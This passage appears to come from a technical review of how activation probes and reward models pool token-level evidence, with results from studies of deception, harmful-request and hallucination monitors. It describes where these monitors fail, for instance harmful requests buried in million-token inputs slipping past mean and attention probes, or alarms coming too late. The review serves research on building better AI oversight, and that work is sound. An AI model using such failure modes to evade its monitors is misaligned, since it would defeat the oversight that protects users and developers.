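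A probe may not use the part of the available context that matters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) describes a probe that uses the last token of a text containing a rule and a case to judge against it. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change the probe's accuracy. The probe appears to detect a general signal of wrongdoing in the case itself.

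### Steering with the same directions

Bajwa and Poesio also tried *steering*, which means adding a probe's direction to the model's activations to change what it does. They asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and measured $D = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no})$. The effect of steering a transcript without the behaviour is

$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

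A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the real difference between the two kinds of transcript.

When Bajwa and Poesio steered with the probe directions, the mean-pooled difference of means generally had the largest effect for deception and high stakes. For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction worked best. On maths, its effect rose steadily from −1.28 to 0.77 as they increased the steering strength from −2 to 2. The mean-pooled logistic regression direction had almost no effect, and the difference of means gave erratic results. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that averaging diluted both directions. Steering with the last-token directions would have tested this, but they left these out.

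Detection and steering may also work best at different tokens. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directions from the last prompt token steered the model better, although probes at that token detected almost no spontaneous deception.

### Uncertainty and truthfulness

Two other studies from 2026 complicate the sycophancy result. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Their measure, the *prediction-rejection ratio*, removes answers in order of estimated uncertainty and tracks the average quality of those that remain:

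$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the resulting quality curve. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores 0. The table gives averages for two models and three datasets.

| Tokens used | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of response tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | 0.20 |
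| Random response token | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Last context token | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Mean of all tokens, including context | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The mean of the response tokens was the most robust choice, but most of these responses were too short for averaging to dilute the signal much. Answers average 1.5 words in one dataset and 2.3 in another. In the third, PubMedQA, they average 37 words, and every pooling rule scored about zero or worse on unfamiliar data, so the mean's advantage must come almost entirely from the short answers. A random response token did about as well as the last one on unfamiliar data, so the final position has no special importance here, unlike the full stop after "Germany".

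Averaging over the context as well as the response does cause dilution. The context comes before the answer, so its activations can reflect how hard the question is but not which answer the model happened to give. Adding the context tokens cut the score from 0.27 to 0.07, a much larger change than switching from the response mean to the response's last token.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared pooling rules on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews.

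| | AUROC, last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

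The mean did slightly worse than the last token on truthfulness and no worse on sentiment. That fits the earlier pattern, because a review expresses its opinion throughout, while a single detail can make an answer false.

Taking the maximum score over tokens did worst everywhere, even though it should be good at finding a single detail. Sadeghi and Becker computed its direction from last tokens only and then applied it to every token, although activations elsewhere in a text have different averages. Their result therefore shows that a last-token direction works poorly at other positions, and a direction trained on all positions might do better. The maximum is also a poor fit for truthfulness. A high score means "true", so the maximum is the score of the most truthful-looking token, but a single false detail makes an answer false. The minimum would suit this task better, but they did not test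 it.

Averaging over tasks can hide how much the choice of pooling rule matters. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Across all the concepts, the best rule averaged 0.780 and using only the last token averaged 0.764, a gap of 0.016. On the concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113. The overall gap is smaller partly because the average includes six concepts so easy that every rule scores above 0.90 on them.

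Before choosing a rule, researchers could compute a separate AUROC at each position in the text to see where the evidence is. For matched pairs like the one about Bishkek, the AUROC should stay at 0.5 until the country appears and then rise sharply. In AI Liar, it could be high from the first word of the reply. For high-stakes requests, it would probably be modest throughout.

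## Mean, maximum and learned pooling in monitors of long text

Most of the texts in those tests were short. A deployed monitor handles inputs from a one-line question to a million tokens of code, usually with one probe and one threshold. Length matters a lot in that setting because it affects a mean and a maximum in opposite ways.

### How length affects each score

Suppose a harmful text of $n$ tokens contains $k$ signal tokens, whose probe scores are higher than normal by $\mu$ on average. Every token's score also varies at random with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the others. By the same arithmetic as for a mean loss, the separation between the mean scores of harmful and harmless texts, in standard deviations, is

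$$\frac{k\mu/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

With $k = 10$ and $\mu = 3\sigma$, the separation falls from 3 at 100 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000, and the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.58.

Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each one is another chance for noise to produce a high score. For normally distributed noise, the largest of $n$ values grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is 3.0σ at 100 tokens, 4.3σ at 10,000 and 5.3σ at a million. A threshold that suits short texts therefore causes many false alarms on long ones. A threshold of 3.72σ flags 1% of harmless texts of 100 tokens and 63% of harmless texts of 10,000.

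Raising the threshold for longer texts brings the false alarms back down to 1%, but the monitor then misses more harm:

| Length in tokens | Harmful texts caught by the mean | Harmful texts caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% |

The maximum does better than the mean at every length here, but it still fails at a million tokens because no signal token stands out enough. If $\mu$ were 6σ, the maximum would catch nearly every harmful text of a million tokens, while the mean would still catch about 1%.

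A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. If the ten signal tokens are adjacent, a ten-token window over them averages 3σ. The noise in a window's average is 0.32σ, so the highest average among a million harmless windows is only about 1.7σ. The method fails if the signal tokens are far apart, since a window with only one of them averages 0.3σ.

Noise in real text is not independent. If any two tokens' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

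$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right)$$

The second term does not shrink with length. With $\rho = 0.1$, the separation in the example is 0.91 at 100 tokens and 0.0095 at 10,000, so correlation makes the mean much worse. But correlation can make the maximum's false alarms rise more slowly with length. If each run of ten neighbouring tokens shares the same noise, 10,000 tokens provide only 1,000 independent chances of a high score. Averaging over ten-token windows would then remove little noise.

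All this assumes a fixed number of signal tokens. If they instead make up a fixed share $c$ of the text, then $k = cn$. When the noise is independent, the separation under the mean is then $c\mu\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, so a longer text is easier to classify.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) contains a case in which averaging dilutes a difference in exact proportion to length. For the pairs of texts it compares, the difference between the mean activations equals the difference at the last token divided by the length of the claim. Removing that division raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022, with the largest gain on a dataset with long claims and no gain on one with short claims. Logistic regression probes did equally well with and without the division.

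### Harmful requests in very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested pooling rules on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 harmful multi-turn conversations, and made the long test inputs by combining a request with the contents of several code repositories.

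In the formulas below, $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is a learned measure of how much attention that token should get.

| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{a_j}s_j \,/\, \sum_j e^{a_j}$ |
| MultiMax | $\sum_h \max_j s_{h,j}$ |
| Rolling attention | $\max_t \left( \sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}s_j \,/\, \sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} \right)$ |

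MultiMax has several *heads*, each with its own learned weights, and adds up the highest token score from each head $h$. The rolling probe computes an attention-weighted average in every ten-token window and takes the highest average. The attention and rolling probes also have several heads, which the formulas leave out.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version. They chose the thresholds on short prompts. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests each probe missed, and the last two give the share of ordinary harmless inputs it flagged.

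| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
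| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The first two rows come close to a controlled experiment. Both probes learned their weights by averaging over tokens, but in use the second takes the highest value of a moving average. This change cut the miss rate on long requests from 99.13% to 1.73% and raised the false alarm rate on long inputs from 0.5% to 13.55%. Using MultiMax on a probe trained with attention also reduced misses and increased false alarms. The derivation predicts both changes.

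Attention can put most of its weight on a few tokens, so its failure is harder to explain. It probably failed because the sum in its denominator grows with the length of the text. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an $a_j$ 7 higher than every other token's, which gives each about 1,100 times as much weight. Together they get 99% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 52% in one of 10,000 and 1% in one of a million. Training a probe on short texts does little to widen the gap, because the harmful tokens already get nearly all the weight. To keep the same share in a text 100 times as long, the gap would have to grow by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

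In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 harmless long inputs and missed most of the harmful ones. This is the opposite of their claim that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts". Since the attention probe had no false alarms, a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the harmful requests it missed. A lower threshold would probably not help the mean probe, which barely distinguished harmful long inputs (0.87% flagged) from harmless ones (0.5% flagged).

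Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe, which suggests that its design was adequate but its training texts were too short. However, the activations from long inputs did not fit in the processors' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling probe got similar results when trained only on short texts.

The differences among the best probes are too small to rank them. Nearly all the miss rates on long inputs are multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe's 3.03% probably represents seven missed requests. The researchers estimate that this probe would beat another leading design, found by an automated search, in only 51% of repeated experiments. The selected probe's advantage over the mean probe is much more certain.

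The miss rates also depend on the thresholds. In an earlier version of the analysis, the weight of a missed request relative to a false alarm was a fifth of what it was later, which led to higher thresholds. With those thresholds, the mean probe missed every harmful long input, and the selected probe missed 9.96% of them instead of 3.03%.

The mean probe may also have been at a disadvantage because the training setup suited larger probes. On public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. But poor training can't explain why the mean probe missed 99% of long requests and only 14% of short ones. On the public datasets, where the training and test texts were alike, attention scored 0.983 and MultiMax 0.979, so the maximum had no advantage when length did not change.

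### When the whole text is relevant

Each long input in the Gemini test contains one harmful request among a lot of irrelevant code. Other properties depend on much more of the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for synthetic requests and tested them on six other datasets.

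Attention, the plain mean and *softmax pooling* did best, with only small differences among them. Softmax pooling weights each token by its own score, so it falls between a mean and a maximum. Using only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the highest 40-token average nearly matched the best rules on a medical dataset, where a few specific words may have indicated the stakes, but did less well elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the importance of context, because only the best three rules take every token into account.

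Their attention probe could still make the mistakes typical of a maximum or a mean. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when they removed the word "emergency". It also gave a request for help with harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to block users directly. A probe can instead select the cases that a larger model should check. A false alarm then uses computing time rather than interrupting a user, so rules like the maximum become more practical.

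Learned pooling also needs enough suitable training data. With small training sets, the mean did best of the rules McKenzie and colleagues tested. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling when the two classes were unbalanced. An attention probe must learn which tokens to use as well as how to score them, and it has few examples to learn from when one class is rare. Giving the classes equal weight helped a good deal. In one test of transfer between models, attention nearly matched the mean on short replies but did much worse on long ones, and balancing the classes removed only part of the difference.

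Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, found better results for a maximum when detecting *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Their detector first converts each token's activation $h_i$ into 256 learned features. It then takes the maximum of each feature over the text and combines these maxima:

$$v_j = \max_i \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot h_i), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

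ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Different features can take their maxima from different tokens, so the score can combine evidence from several places. On short answers, this detector had a higher AUROC than the same design with a mean instead of a maximum in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was between 0.015 and 0.021, depending on the model.

The order of the steps mattered. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations before computing any features, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 cases. Like Sadeghi and Becker's poor results with a maximum, this suggests that taking the maximum works well only if the probe has been trained to detect the relevant signal at each token.

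Fujikawa and Sato attribute the maximum's advantage to its effect on training. If a feature is active on only one token in ten, averaging reduces both its effect on the score and the corrections that training makes to its weights. In the simplest version of their theorem, where the active activations are equally large and every feature is this sparse, the squared size of the correction is at least 100 times as large with a maximum as with a mean. The result covers only a single training step from the same weights, so it does not prove that a maximum produces a better finished detector.

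The maximum's advantage over the mean was no bigger on long answers, although dilution might be expected to increase it. On answers of about 740 tokens, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and both scored 0.739 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The labels may explain this. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked names, dates and other details lacked support. The number of errors needed therefore grows with the number of details, so the mean does not lose its signal as the text gets longer.

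### Training on labels for whole exchanges

A monitor that can stop a reply partway through must score every token, but its training labels often cover only the whole exchange between user and model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with this mismatch when training probes at Anthropic to detect harmful content.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text. One then turns harmful and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. The activations in the shared opening are identical, so no probe can tell the exchanges apart there. A standard loss applied to every token would push the predicted probability of harm toward 0.5 throughout the opening, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

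Their solution has two parts. First, they average the probe's raw scores (its logits) over the latest $M$ tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. A single token with an oddly high score then has little effect. Second, they weight the loss at each position by how strongly the smoothed score indicates harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

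Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability, and BCE is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. The constant $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. If the probe gives every position the same score, as an untrained probe might, the weights are equal and the loss is a plain mean.

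Suppose the smoothed score is −4 at 90 positions in the opening and 3 at ten harmful positions. Each harmful position gets about 1,100 times as much weight as each opening position. The table compares the loss for this exchange with the loss for a harmless exchange that has one mistaken score of 3 and 99 scores of −4.

| | Plain mean loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange, correct scores throughout | 3.62 | 0.08 |
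| Harmless exchange, one false alarm | 0.05 | 2.80 |

The plain mean gives the probe a large penalty for correctly treating the opening as harmless and almost none for the false alarm. The weighted loss reverses this, which suits a monitor that stops the reply after one alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information from a model. They set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the largest number of harmful replies. Adding either one improved the result, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse. Training on the highest score so far did less well, possibly because each training step then learns from only one position.

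These tests cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how the probe would perform on inputs as long as those in the Gemini test. The derivation suggests that false alarms would increase with length, because a single high smoothed score anywhere triggers an alarm.

### Labels for names and dates

Labels for particular words are more informative than a label for the whole exchange, but they can still be too broad. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each such detail, or *entity*, as supported or not. If only the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002" are wrong, a loss on every token would also train the probe to flag "born" and "in".

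They therefore added a *span-max* loss, which uses only the highest probability within each marked span of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

The first sum covers all tokens, each with its label $y_i$ and the probe's probability $p_i$, and the second covers the marked spans. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If the detail is invented, the mean loss per token is 1.75, but the span-max loss is 0.11. If the detail is correct, the span-max loss is 2.30, because every token in a correct span should score low.

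During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The first sum trains the probe on every token early on, and the second later focuses it on the most informative token in each span. In the first sum, Obeso and colleagues also gave tokens inside marked spans ten times the weight of other tokens, because ordinary words are far more numerous and easy to classify as harmless, and would otherwise have dominated the loss.

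On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. The best measure based on the model's own uncertainty reached 0.71. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the span-max loss from the benefit of the detailed labels. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers inserted 904 known mistakes into text from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as mistakes.

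Taking a maximum within a span avoids most of the problem with length, because a name or date has only a few tokens. The problem returns when a monitor flags an answer for any one suspicious detail. The stronger probe found 72% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of correct ones. If these errors were independent, an answer with 20 correct details would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

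Training on long answers also mattered. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05.

### Alarms that come too late

An AUROC for whole replies doesn't reveal when a monitor raised its alarm. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a test for failures that start at an identifiable token, which they call the *onset*. Their procedure, PREWARN, has three steps:

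1. Choose a threshold on separate validation data that keeps errors below a set limit, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy replies.
2. Run the monitor on the test replies with that threshold.
3. Compare the position of each alarm with the onset.

They tried it on a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length, here 4,096 tokens. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each wrote ten replies to 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels for the test replies. These are some of the results with a limit of 5% false alarms:

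| Monitor | AUROC | Failing replies with an alarm | First alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length rule | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Apertus, linear probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The last two columns cover only the replies that triggered an alarm. The length rule flags a reply only when it reaches the maximum length. Its AUROC is nearly perfect because every failing reply gets that long and few healthy ones do, but it always flags them too late to stop the loop. On Mistral, the probe detects loops well, but usually after they have started.

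De Negri and colleagues score each reply by its highest token score, so a longer reply has more chances of a high score. With this method, even random token scores gave an AUROC of 0.89 on Apertus. If token scores are independent and random, the chance that a reply of $n_1$ tokens has a higher maximum than one of $n_2$ tokens is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, which is also 0.89 for 4,096 and 500 tokens. An AUROC based on a maximum should therefore be compared with the AUROC of random scores on the same texts, especially when harmful and harmless texts differ in length.

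AUROC also poorly predicted which probe would warn early. Across the layers of Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96, but the share of tokens that the probe flagged among the last 256 before the onset varied by a factor of seven. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token in each reply, which was usually deep inside the loop, they lost almost all the early warnings, but the AUROC did not change.

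Flagging more tokens before the onset doesn't necessarily produce earlier alarms. Adding small trainable components to Apertus's layers raised the share of flagged tokens in the last 256 tokens before the onset from 19% to 52%, but the share of replies with a first alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags were in replies that already had an early alarm.

Some of the early warnings may only reflect length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after most healthy replies have ended, so a probe could learn that a long reply is likely to fail. The warnings also carried over poorly to new kinds of prompts, where the share of first alarms that came before the loop started fell to 20% for the linear probe on Llama and 12% for the one on Mistral.

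Whether a probe can warn early depends partly on its training. De Negri and colleagues trained theirs to classify the 256 tokens before the loop started as positive. The softmax-weighted loss does nearly the opposite, because it lets a probe classify everything before the harmful content as harmless. That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms on innocent openings, but it does little to train the probe to detect signs of harm that has not yet appeared.

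## Reward models and preference pairs that share most of their words

A monitor scores one text at a time, but much of the training that makes chatbots helpful and safe compares two replies to the same prompt. Words that appear in both replies can cancel out in that comparison.

### From a pair to a loss

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, a reward model with scores $r$ usually trains on the *Bradley–Terry loss*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the chosen reply winning:

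$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot $\pi_\theta$ directly on the pairs and keeps a frozen copy from before this training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward of a reply is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it, times a constant $\beta$. As Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, this reward is a plain sum over tokens:

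$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss.

### Which shared words cancel

Suppose the two replies have the same first $k$ tokens. At each of these positions the same token follows the same text, so its term is identical in both sums and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

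$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \sum_{t>k} r_t^{w} - \sum_{t>k} r_t^{l}$$

Here $r_t^w$ and $r_t^l$ are the terms for single tokens. The terms for the shared opening cancel exactly whatever the model's parameters are, so the opening contributes nothing to the gradient and does not dilute the comparison, even if it is a thousand tokens long. Training can still change the opening's probabilities indirectly, because every position uses the same parameters.

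Identical words after the first difference do not cancel, because the text before them differs. The table gives made-up log ratios, before multiplying by $\beta$, for two short replies about methotrexate.

| | Take | it | once | a | week / day | with | food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen ("week") | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Rejected ("day") | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
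| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards differ by 0.38, which gives a preference probability of 0.59 and a loss of 0.52. Nearly all of the difference comes from the dose, but "with food" adds a little. In longer replies, these small differences at later words can matter. If the differences at 100 later words vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.35, their sum has a standard deviation of 3.5, as large as the contribution of the deciding word.

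Some variants of DPO divide each sum by the length of the reply, so that long replies gain no advantage. If the lengths $n_w$ and $n_l$ differ, the common opening no longer cancels and leaves

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_w} - \frac{1}{n_l}\right)\sum_{t \le k} r_t$$

Suppose the rejected reply ends at "day", so that it has five tokens and the chosen reply has seven. Each token in the shared opening, "Take it once a", then has a coefficient of −0.057, compared with 0.143 for "week". Training would lower the probability of the shared opening because the chosen reply is longer. If the chosen reply were shorter, training would raise that probability.

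### One score at the last token

The most common kind of reward model reads only the activation at the last token. In the notation of Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, where $h$ is that activation and $W_r$ is a list of learned weights, the difference between two replies is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = (h_w - h_l) \cdot W_r$$

The formula doesn't divide by length, so it doesn't dilute a wrong word. But the word affects the score only if it changes the final activation in a direction that the output weights are sensitive to. The network builds that activation with attention, whose weights add up to one. It can put most of that weight on the decisive word or spread it over the whole reply.

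Huo and colleagues tested what each model's final activation contains by training a probe on it to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. The probe reached 90.9% accuracy on one 8-billion-parameter reward model, but only 54.5% on both UltraRM-13B and the much smaller RM-Gemma-2B. The identical figures suggest that those two probes gave every reply the same label. The probe on an ordinary 13-billion-parameter chat model reached 78.1%. UltraRM-13B still averaged slightly higher than that chat model across all six properties tested, 74.4% against 73.5%, because it did better on qualities such as coherence.

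Even when the decisive word affects a reply's score, other features can affect it more. If the correct dose raises the score by 0.1 and an extra paragraph of friendly advice raises it by 0.5, a reply with the wrong dose and the extra paragraph scores higher than one with the correct dose but without the paragraph.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length by placing a single factual or safety-related error at different points in replies of different lengths. Accuracy depended on the error's position. It also depended strongly on reply length for reward models that write their verdict as text, but models that compute a single score were robust to length. This is good evidence that a last-token score largely avoids dilution by length, though it can still miss an error in an unfavourable position.

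### Tests with small differences

Early benchmarks for reward models often paired a reply from a strong model with one from a weak model. These replies differ so much that a reward model can pick the better one without detecting any specific mistake. Newer benchmarks use smaller differences. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) includes a proof that if $a < b$ and $b < c$, then $a < c$. The incorrect version cites the same two assumptions in the opposite order, so both proofs contain the same words.

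*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models notice subtle changes of content when style points the other way. Its 1,327 test items each contain three versions of a correct reply and three of an incorrect one. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the versions are a short answer, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with formatting. Combining them gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

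- In the easy group, the correct reply has the more elaborate style.
- In the normal group, the styles match.
- In the hard group, the incorrect reply has the more elaborate style.

When the benchmark appeared, even leading reward models averaged only 46.6% under interference from style, and guessing would have given 50%.

More recent scores are higher. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, trained a model to list the differences between two replies and mark each one as material or immaterial before choosing between them. The table compares this model with others on RM-Bench and on the older RewardBench, whose Chat-Hard section has subtler comparisons than its Chat section.

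| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench Chat-Hard | RewardBench Safety | RM-Bench Chat | RM-Bench Safety | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, 8B | 89.4 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 73.1 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | 96.6 | 60.5 | 77.8 | 54.2 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 99.2 | 69.5 | 87.2 | 61.7 | 85.5 | 67.1 |
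| SteerLM-RM-70B | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 56.4 | 51.2 | 52.5 |

RightDiff has the best overall RM-Bench score in the comparison, but the commercial models compared date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Most of these models score highest on the safety part of RM-Bench, probably because many safety pairs contrast a refusal with an answer, which differ from the first words on. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a single dangerous word in an otherwise good reply.

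SteerLM-RM-70B shows the risk of relying on one safety benchmark. It has the highest RewardBench safety score in the table, 92.8%, but its accuracy on the RM-Bench safety pairs is about chance.

Small differences also make pairs harder to label correctly. RewardBench 2's factuality section uses rejected replies that GPT-4o was told to write with subtle errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from this section and found that about half were mislabeled. In some, the chosen reply also contained invented facts. Because the audit examined only suspicious items, the error rate for the whole section should be much lower. Still, when a reward model scores the rejected reply higher than a similar chosen reply, its ranking may be correct.

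### Easy pairs in the average

A reward model's benchmark score is an average over pairs, so it could hide a failure on the difficult pairs even if the model responded perfectly to the decisive word in every pair it gets right. Better scoring of the tokens would not fix this.

On RM-Bench, a model that scored 95%, 80% and 50% on the easy, normal and hard groups would average 75%, and so would a model that scored 75% on all three. The first model would do no better than chance when style and correctness conflict, which is when a reward model is most likely to reinforce bad behavior in a chatbot. We can't tell from RightDiff's score of 76.1% which of these patterns its results are closer to.

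JudgeLRM's measured scores show the same problem. It averages 79% over Chat and Chat-Hard, with near-perfect results on the easy Chat pairs and 60.5% on Chat-Hard. RightDiff scores lower than JudgeLRM on Chat but 22 points higher on Chat-Hard.

RewardBench 2 also makes the task harder by requiring a model to pick the best of four replies on most of its 1,865 items, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench, 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 72.7% on Long-form RewardBench, which also mostly uses four replies. Part of that drop comes from the format. A model that gets 95.1% of independent comparisons right would rank the best reply above all three others 86% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that the newer comparisons are harder too.

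### Credit for single tokens in DPO

A loss on whole replies still has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. DPO multiplies every token's log ratio by the same $\beta$. If two replies differ in 60 words and only one of those words matters, the other 59 get the same weight as the one that does.

Most preference pairs differ in much of their wording, because people and models usually write the two replies independently. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 pairs from a popular dataset by *edit distance*, the amount of rewriting needed to turn one reply into the other. Identical replies have a distance of zero. Even the most similar sixth of the pairs averaged 0.57, and the least similar sixth averaged 0.95. The methotrexate replies share far more of their words than these ordinary pairs do.

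In one example, training with DPO produced nearly the same reward for every token. The prompt asked for the first number after sorting 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order. DPO gave a lower reward to some wrong tokens, such as "13", but otherwise hardly distinguished the important words from the rest.

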